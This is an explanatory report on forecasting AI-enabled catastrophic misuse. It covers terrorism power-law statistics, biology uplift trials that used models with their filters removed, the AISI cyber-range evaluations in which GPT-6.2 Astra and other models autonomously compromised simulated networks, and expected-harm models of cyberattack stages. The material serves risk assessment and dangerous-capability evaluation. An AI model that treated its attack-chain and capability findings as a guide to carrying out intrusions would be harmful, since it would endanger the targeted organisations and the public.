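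| α | At least 2,749 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths | At least 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 219 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2.4 | 385 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2.3 | 675 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 3,638 | 100 | 10 |

Lowering α from 2.4 to 2.0 multiplies the figure by less than 10 for an attack as deadly as September 11, by 40 for one that kills 100,000 people, and by 100 for one that kills a million. Even within the stated margin of error, 2.3 to 2.5, the figure for 100,000 deaths varies by a factor of six.

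At the 2007 rate, terrorists would carry out about 165 attacks a year that each kill at least ten people. An attack that kills at least 100,000 would then happen about once in 2,400 years if the power-law exponent α is 2.4, and about once in 60 years if it is 2.0. A government could reasonably ignore the first risk but not the second.

Both values are plausible. Clauset and Woodard got an α of about 1.93 for international attacks alone, in which attacker and target come from different countries. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave 2.91 for attacks with at least 39 deaths. An analyst therefore has to choose a reference class, the set of past events used to estimate how likely a new one is. The data can't show whether a future AI-assisted attack belongs with international terrorism or with terrorism in general.

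The choice also affects expected harm. With an α of 2.4, attacks that kill at least ten people kill 35 on average. With an α of 2.0, the formula has no finite average, because ever larger attacks keep raising it. If the death toll can't exceed the world's eight billion people, the average is about 215.

The Red Fort bombing is the only well-documented attack with a reported link to AI that killed at least ten people. On the same curve, with an α of 2.4, only about one in ten attacks that kill at least ten people kills 50 or more, so it's no surprise that no AI-linked attack is known to have done so. One would expect a death toll of at least 100,000 about once in 400,000 such attacks.

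The history of terrorism therefore gives the extrapolation argument little support at the highest levels of harm, unless AI changes the curve. If AI doubled the number of attacks of every size, the number with at least 100,000 deaths would only double. If it also made large attacks relatively more common, lowering α from 2.4 to 2.2, that number would rise by another factor of six.

### Where the curve breaks down

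White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objects to predicting rare events from past events alone. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, admit that the regularity in how often attacks of different sizes occur is a puzzle, since each attack depends heavily on local circumstances. But they think it suggests that the frequency of much smaller attacks may give accurate estimates for large ones. Their case is good for attacks of up to a few thousand deaths, where there are data, but White's objection is stronger for much larger attacks.

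The method assumes that the processes that produced past attacks will stay the same, which Clauset and Woodard call a strong assumption. A new cause of harm would violate it. They put the chance of a chemical or biological attack the size of September 11 between 1968 and 2007 at 2.3%, compared with 37% for explosives. Very few people could make chemical or biological weapons in that period, so the 2.3% would be a poor guide to the risk if many people could. As 80,000 Hours points out, scientists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. A curve fitted to the deaths from each bomb dropped before August 1945 would not have predicted the death toll from an atomic bomb.

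A power law also has no maximum, so it assigns a small probability even to an attack that kills 20 billion people, more than twice the number alive. Conventional weapons have much lower limits, because a bomb kills only people near it and a gunman can shoot only until someone intervenes. For guns and bombs, even 2.5 in a million is probably too high an estimate for 100,000 deaths. The two alternative curves that Clauset and Woodard tried fall off faster than the power law, and the data couldn't show which of the three was right.

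Attackers and defenders also learn from each other. After September 11, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors, so the same attack would now be harder. Clauset and Woodard note that their data already reflect past prevention, since the database records only attacks that got through. The curve will therefore be wrong if prevention improves or collapses.

In computer security, Schneier expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. Schneier imagines tools that remove flaws from software before it goes on sale, but calls the period before then "kind of scary". If that's right, serious cyberattacks could increase for some years and then decline, and a curve fitted to past attacks would predict neither change.

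Pathogens pose a different problem because they spread without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case ends after about ten. If each infects 1.1 others and nobody changes their behaviour, the outbreak can reach more than a sixth of the population, which worldwide is over a billion people. A small difference in how well a pathogen spreads can therefore turn a minor incident into a global one, and the record of bombings and shootings contains no similar jump.

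### What four quiet years prove

ChatGPT has been available for four years, and no AI-assisted attack is known to have killed even a hundred people. A simple calculation shows how much reassurance this provides. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of q a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. Any rate above about 3/n a year would therefore give less than a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes, so 3/n is called the 95% upper bound on the rate.

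Four years without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 0.75 a year, or an average of three catastrophes every four years. Hardly anyone thinks the true rate is that high, so the quiet period rules out almost no one's estimate. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats all four years alike, although the chatbots of 2022 were far less capable than current models. For a model released six months ago, the bound is six catastrophes a year. Longer records give tighter bounds. No terrorist has killed a thousand people with a biological weapon in the 80 years since the Second World War, which gives a bound of just under 4% a year. That is a useful limit on the baseline risk, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to that risk.

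Years without a catastrophe should still shift people's estimates a little. Suppose an analyst in 2022 thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was either 1% or 20%, and considered the two equally likely. The chance of four years without one was 96% if the lower figure was right and 41% if the higher one was. The analyst should now be about 70% confident in the lower figure.

Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012 to 2021 shows how slowly such evidence accumulates. They estimated that if attacks continued at about the 2007 rate, there was a 19% to 46% chance of another attack as deadly as September 11, depending on the curve. By the usual counts, no such attack occurred. That outcome had an 81% chance under the most optimistic curve and a 54% chance under the power law, so it favours the optimistic curve by only 1.5 to 1.

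### Is it a mistake to wait for a trend?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no reliable way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. No set of past events is similar enough to supply a frequency, and there is no well-tested theory to calculate from. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check their record on events that almost never happen. The objection applies nearly as well to an attack that kills a million people.

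Critics are right that these numbers are unreliable, as the fortyfold range for 100,000 deaths shows. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to require safeguards. If it requires none, it is acting as though the risk is too small to justify their cost, and it has no better evidence for that view than for the opposite one.

Another sceptic, Lawson (2026), argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that fear of technological disasters helped divert American attention from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) treats AI-enabled terrorism as a serious threat but argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about the same importance as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The historical record supports this, since explosives account for far more of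 the estimated risk of a large attack than chemical and biological weapons do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

The sceptics' best evidence that a $100 billion cyberattack is unlikely comes from the much lower cost of past attacks. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than NotPetya.

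Predicting catastrophic attacks from smaller ones has a weakness that *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that a river seems the greatest in the world to someone who has never seen a greater one. The paper argues that analysts of AI risk face an even more basic difficulty than missing probabilities, because nobody has thought of many of the possible disasters. It therefore proposes inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically and combining this work with quantitative analysis. This could uncover dangers that no database contains, though a detailed story is easy to believe and could make a danger seem likelier than it is.

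Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that "we might feel safer than we are" because there is no long record of how people use and misuse language models. Véliz also thinks society can't wait for things to go wrong and then correct them, because they could go very badly wrong the first time.

The rarity of catastrophes supports Véliz. Suppose AI doubled the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year. Over the next 50 years, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 0.5 to 1. That is too few events to tell the two rates apart, and each additional data point would mean thousands of deaths. Waiting for a trend makes sense for frequent crimes such as fraud, but a trend in the rarest attacks would become visible only long after safeguards were needed.

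One of the anonymous experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues similarly expected that, without further precautions, AI help for novices would increase "tail risk", the chance of the very largest harms. That would change the shape of the curve, which is the kind of change a count of small attacks is least able to reveal.

### Predictions that events could refute

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard researchers in October 2026, could make the dispute more concrete. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI help may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. The paper's authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. Casper was also one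 of Peppin's co-authors in 2024, so the people who doubted the early evidence overlap with those who now warn of an attack.

Casper told Pazzanese that a "major" event means a terrorist incident above the thresholds in the California and New York laws, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Casper also said it is fairly easy to predict that the main routes to a very harmful attack are biological, chemical and cyber, and that the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

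The first major attack could contradict both expectations. If it were a bombing planned with a chatbot, AI companies would have been concentrating on the wrong weapons, which is the concern raised in the Breaking Defense article. If the attacker had used a closed model with strong safeguards, the expectation about attackers' choice of model would be wrong.

The second test would be hard to apply fairly. After a successful attack, almost any safeguard will look poor, so someone would need to define "poorly safeguarded" in advance. Investigators might also never find out that an attacker had used an open-weight model.

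A larger limitation is that the nine predictions cover how the first major attack will happen, not how likely it is. A sceptic who thinks such an attack is very unlikely could accept all nine, and a decade without one would not refute any of them. To test the disagreement about likelihood, both sides would have to publish probabilities of an attack by specific dates.

Suppose believers in the extrapolation argument gave a 20% chance of a major attack by the end of 2028, and sceptics gave 2%. An attack would favour the believers by ten to one, whereas the absence of one would favour the sceptics by only 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Forecasts of smaller events would be more informative. Each side could forecast the number of AI-assisted attacks that kill at least ten people, or of cyberattacks that cost more than $100 million. These events are common enough that a few years of counting could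 show which side was closer.

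## Testing how much AI helps an attacker

Researchers can measure uplift without waiting for attacks. In an uplift trial, they give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare how many in each group succeed. These trials are especially valuable for biological weapons because there have been very few attacks to study. In cybersecurity, researchers more often let an AI system attack a simulated network by itself.

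### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all pick AI, and they might have done better than the others even without it. Random assignment spreads talent, experience and enthusiasm roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results is probably due to AI.

The control group can use the internet but not AI. Real attackers already have search engines, so a comparison with people who had no internet would count information available on Wikipedia as uplift.

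Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs many of the same skills. This substitution is probably the weakest part of the design, because nobody can check how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the real one.

Researchers also publish which outcome is their main one before they see any results. Otherwise, they might choose a measure that looks significant only by chance. If a trial has 20 independent measures and AI affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

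### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 novices with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so the novices were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 participants could use both AI and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

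The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but had to work out which methods and materials to use. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

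The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the standard for one core task after the laboratory work had ended, but before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a standard to favour either one. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, provided part of the funding and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

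The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The figures for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
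| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI and five without it did. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), so this outcome provides no evidence that AI helped.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but a fair coin lands heads at least four times in five flips about 19% of the time. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without it (P = 0.025). Because the researchers tested several tasks, a single result with this P value is only suggestive.

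### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The main result is very imprecise because few people succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial can't establish that AI gives no uplift, because it would miss a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three.

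Modest improvements at individual tasks can nearly double the chance of completing all of them. If a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. Raising the chance at each task to 50% raises the overall chance to 12.5%.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They then broke the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Each step follows from the one before, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, and the 21 results are not independent. The combined estimate is also weaker evidence than a clear main outcome would have been, because the researchers chose that analysis afterwards. Still, a modest benefit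 from AI looks more likely than none.

### Why written tests show more uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same month, found a much larger effect. Novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert results, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

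This study was smaller and less tightly controlled than Active Site's. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds mostly did one task under one condition. A few participants found some of the questions online. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies, since this study's interval begins almost exactly where the laboratory trial's ends.

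A difference in models can't explain the gap either, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't seem to explain it, since Active Site's participants had the less restricted versions. In the computer study, about 90% of participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

A more likely reason is that an AI model can finish a written problem by itself. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so a participant could do well by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the manual work, such as keeping cells alive. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

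Novices may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so they may have missed some help. Using AI more was not enough by itself, however, since the heaviest users were not significantly better at growing cells.

Active Site's participants had to do their own planning, so their completion rates already include any advantage AI gave them in planning. Multiplying the two studies' results, a fourfold advantage in planning and a 1.4-fold advantage in the laboratory, would therefore count any planning advantage twice.

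An earlier pilot funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found no statistically significant effect. Ten novices attempted a harmless genetic-engineering task, and those with ChatGPT did somewhat better. With so few people, even a large effect is hard to detect. Suppose four of five people with AI succeed, but only one of five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 10% of the time.

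### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

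| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard beginners find the work. With only 17 of them, though, the difference from the other groups wasn't statistically significant.

The forecasts of 27% for the AI group were clearly too high. Four successes out of 77 are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. The forecasters may have been less wrong about uplift, because their predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval.

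The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

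A small revision seems about right. The trial was informative about novices, but the forecasters' definition of an outbreak also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift for novices to only about double the risk of an outbreak.

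They didn't expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written benchmarks have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these figures could be too low. But faster progress on written tests also misled people about the first trial.

### Cyber ranges

An AI agent can carry out every stage of many cyberattacks, so researchers can test it without human participants. They use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines; the agent starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database.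 AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

No model completed the attack before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, initially completed it in two of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later round in which a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The table combines these results with the earlier results Anterola and colleagues collected.

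| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with a smaller computing budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 with a newer version |

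Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. For two successes in ten, Anterola and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 3% to 56%. The same method gives 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the two models' true success rates may have been closer than their scores. Ten failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do something, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

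Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list success rates below 5% for several models that never completed the task, but those failures alone don't show that the rates are that low. The average number of steps completed is better evidence, since Claude Opus 4.6 typically got only halfway. The results also depend on how much computing power AISI allows. It capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the newest models were still improving at that limit.

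A cyber range has no control group, so it measures a model's capability but not its uplift, meaning how much it helps an attacker. A model that completes an attack saves perhaps 20 hours for an expert who could have broken in alone, but it makes the attack possible for a criminal who couldn't have.

### The Zero Energy result

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network in which the designers planted a route for attackers to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to build. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

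AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models received only a goal, and they devised new techniques and built their own tools to reach it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts.

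Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network. But all the runs were on the same network, so they can't show what share of other networks the model could break into.

The test conditions make that question hard to answer. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several that helped the models:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse;
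- no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack;
- one of Windows' security features was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates;
- a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and, unlike most organisations' networks, had no cloud services or real users. But better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could have improved the models' results.

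The result still has some value despite the router error, because the models had to defeat the protected systems once they reached them. But the runs can't show whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Disabling the safeguards makes the result less useful for predicting what an ordinary customer could do than what a thief could do after stealing the model, since the thief can remove its safeguards.

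The lack of live defenders is probably the largest gap. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each step independently has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then stops the attack. Then 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, compared with 72% if the chance were 1% per step. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but the runs don't show how often a human team would have noticed the models and acted in time.

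### Attackers and models outside the tests

None of these tests measures how many people want to carry out an attack. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study. A real attacker might be more determined and have months to work, or might give up for fear of infection or arrest. In the trial, people with AI were more likely to start the tasks. If would-be attackers respond the same way, AI could increase the number of attempts even where it hardly changes the success rate. Many of those attempts would fail, and each would give the police a chance to notice.

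Attackers would also have to get their own materials and laboratory, both of which Active Site provided. Its participants did the steps as separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project. A novice starting from nothing would therefore probably do worse than the control group's 6.6% in the same eight weeks. The effect on uplift is less clear, since AI might help a great deal with setting up a laboratory or hardly at all.

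There is much less evidence about experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks and suggests its size may depend on the user's expertise. An expert needs less help than a novice but can ask better questions and catch more mistakes. Anthropic has reported that biologists with PhDs did about twice as well with its Claude Opus 4.5 model on a written virus-reconstruction task, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial of experts.

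This matters because skilled attackers start closer to success. If AI raised an expert team's chance of success from 30% to 45%, it would add 15 successful attacks per hundred attempts, while doubling a novice's chance from 1% to 2% would add only one. The gap also exists in cybersecurity, where AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

Trials also go out of date quickly. Companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site study was running, according to a post one of its authors wrote for the AI-testing non-profit METR. Participants got access to two new models, but only in the second half. Cyber ranges are quicker to run, but they can also become outdated. Models solved Zero Energy about eight months after first completing The Last Ones. Laboratory uplift may not have grown as fast, because a better model doesn't improve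 a novice's manual skills.

The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using written tests to assess new models in between. This schedule would be tolerable for a model whose owner can tighten its safeguards later, but not for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. In the author's view, the main obstacle to running such trials is that too few people know how. Money is less of an obstacle, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

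## Models of expected harm, worked through for cyberattacks

A cyber range can show how often an AI system breaks into a test network, but forecasting damage also requires the number of attacks and the cost of each. Researchers combine these quantities in models of expected harm. Cyberattacks suit such models better than most kinds of misuse, because attacks happen every day and there is at least some data on attempts, successes and losses.

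### With AI, without AI, and the difference

Analysts calculate a year's expected harm twice and subtract:

uplift = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

As before, N is the number of attempts per year, P is their success rate, and h is the average harm per successful attempt. Values marked 0 describe the baseline, and those marked 1 describe attackers who have AI.

Suppose 50 ransomware gangs each make 40 attempts a year. Of these 2,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success causes an average of $800,000 in damage, for a total of $80 million. With AI, 60 gangs make 50 attempts each, 6% succeed, and the average damage rises to $880,000. The total is now $158.4 million, so the uplift is $78.4 million.

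It's harder to tell how much of the uplift comes from each factor. The extra attempts alone would add $40 million, the higher success rate alone $16 million and the costlier attacks alone $8 million. The remaining $14.4 million arises only when the changes happen together. Analysts can avoid this remainder by comparing the logarithms of the multiples by which each factor rose, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. By this measure, attempts account for about 59% of the uplift, the success rate for 27% and the cost per attack for 14%.

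Murray and colleagues also split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. AI could attract newcomers to a crime without making existing criminals faster, or the reverse, and each effect requires different evidence.

### Six steps from scenario to total

Their method has six steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, lists their work among the field's few foundational publications.

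1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the modellers keep those that are plausible, mostly have precedents and would benefit from AI.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: attackers, attempts, the probability of each stage and the harm.
3. Estimate the baseline from past frequencies, case studies and expert review.
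4. Choose indicators of AI ability. These are usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve given tasks.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a yearly total.

In the second step, small pieces are easier to estimate, and they show which stage holds attackers back. But if one expert imagines a break-in through stolen passwords and another imagines one through a software flaw, the product of their estimates may describe an attack that neither had in mind.

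To check the third step, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers.

Most of the guesswork is in the fourth step. Uplift trials would provide better evidence than benchmarks, but they are expensive and soon out of date, whereas developers can run a benchmark cheaply on every new system. But no data link benchmark scores to the success rates of real criminals, so experts have to estimate the link.

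### How stages combine

An attack chain succeeds only if every required stage does, so the probabilities multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The table shows an invented chain with four abstract stages.

| Situation | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.05% |
| AI makes A certain | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.25% |
| AI makes A, B and C certain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
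| AI helps only with D | 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 1% |

If help made stage A certain to succeed, 399 of every 400 attempts would still fail. Making all three stages other than D certain to succeed would raise the overall success rate to only 1%, because stage D fails 99 times in 100. Raising stage D's success rate to 20% would have the same effect.

A low success rate is reassuring only if attempts are rare. Help with stage A multiplies the success rate by five, so if criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, successes rise from five to 25. Reporting only that the attack "remains very unlikely to succeed" would leave out the 20 extra victims.

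Some stages have alternative routes, any one of which is enough. If the attacker can try them all and their outcomes are independent, the stage succeeds unless every route fails:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

The symbol ∏ means that the failure probabilities of all the routes are multiplied together. If stage D had ten routes with a 1% chance each, it would succeed 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time, and a model with a single route would understate the risk almost tenfold. But if the same defence guards all ten routes, the true figure is still about 1%. If the attacker can try only one route, for example because a failure would alert the victim, the stage's probability of success is that of the route the attacker picks.

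Multiplying stage probabilities also gives the wrong answer if an analyst ignores what success at one stage reveals about the attacker. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five stages 90% of the time, while the others pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate across all attackers is 50%, so multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The true success rate is about 30%, because the skilled half succeeds 59% of the time. The analyst can avoid this error by estimating each stage's probability only for attackers who passed the earlier stages. The second stage's probability would then be 82%, since most attackers who passed the first stage are skilled. Murray and colleagues ask experts for probabilities of this kind, although an expert filling in dozens of numbers can easily forget the condition.

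### Asking experts and simulating the answers

In the fifth step, experts estimate quantities such as how likely a criminal group would be to complete a stage if it had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but mostly failed at harder ones. They do this for about five levels of difficulty. They follow the Delphi method, answering in two rounds with a group discussion in between. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

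Murray and colleagues then fit a curve to each answer. For quantities such as attempts or dollars, the curve's average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the fitted curve. If the most likely number of attackers is 10 but it could be anywhere from zero to 100, the average is about 23. A long upper range therefore pulls the estimate well above the expert's best guess.

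The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each curve, calculates the total harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs above $1 billion is the estimated probability that the expected yearly harm exceeds $1 billion. All the values in a run come from the same expert. Mixing experts' answers would often offset one person's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about damage, which would make the results look more certain than they should.

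Simulation matters because multiplying uncertain quantities increases the uncertainty. Suppose four independent factors are each equally likely to be half or double their best guess. The total can then range from one-sixteenth to 16 times the central estimate, which is the product of the best guesses. Its average is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times that estimate.

In this method, experts give a range for the average harm of an attack, not for the harm of the worst attack in ten thousand. Murray and colleagues say this probably understates the total when damage has a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. They also leave out any link between how often a crime succeeds and how many criminals attempt it, although a crime that starts to work better will presumably attract more criminals.

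### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues apply the method to nine scenarios. These range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to state hackers who steal weapons designs. The scenarios in between involve data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, ransomware, attacks that overload websites, and sabotage of electricity networks.

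The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives. Barrett and colleagues kept an objective only if failing at it would stop the attack. They used news reports, police and government publications, and figures from security companies for the baseline. These sources are patchy because victims often don't disclose attacks and criminals mostly reveal their successes. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failures, which hardly anyone records.

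They measured AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They compared the baseline with the best AI of late 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and with a hypothetical system that solved every task.

Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Barrett and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part, each giving 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results. In the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number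 of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times the model's.

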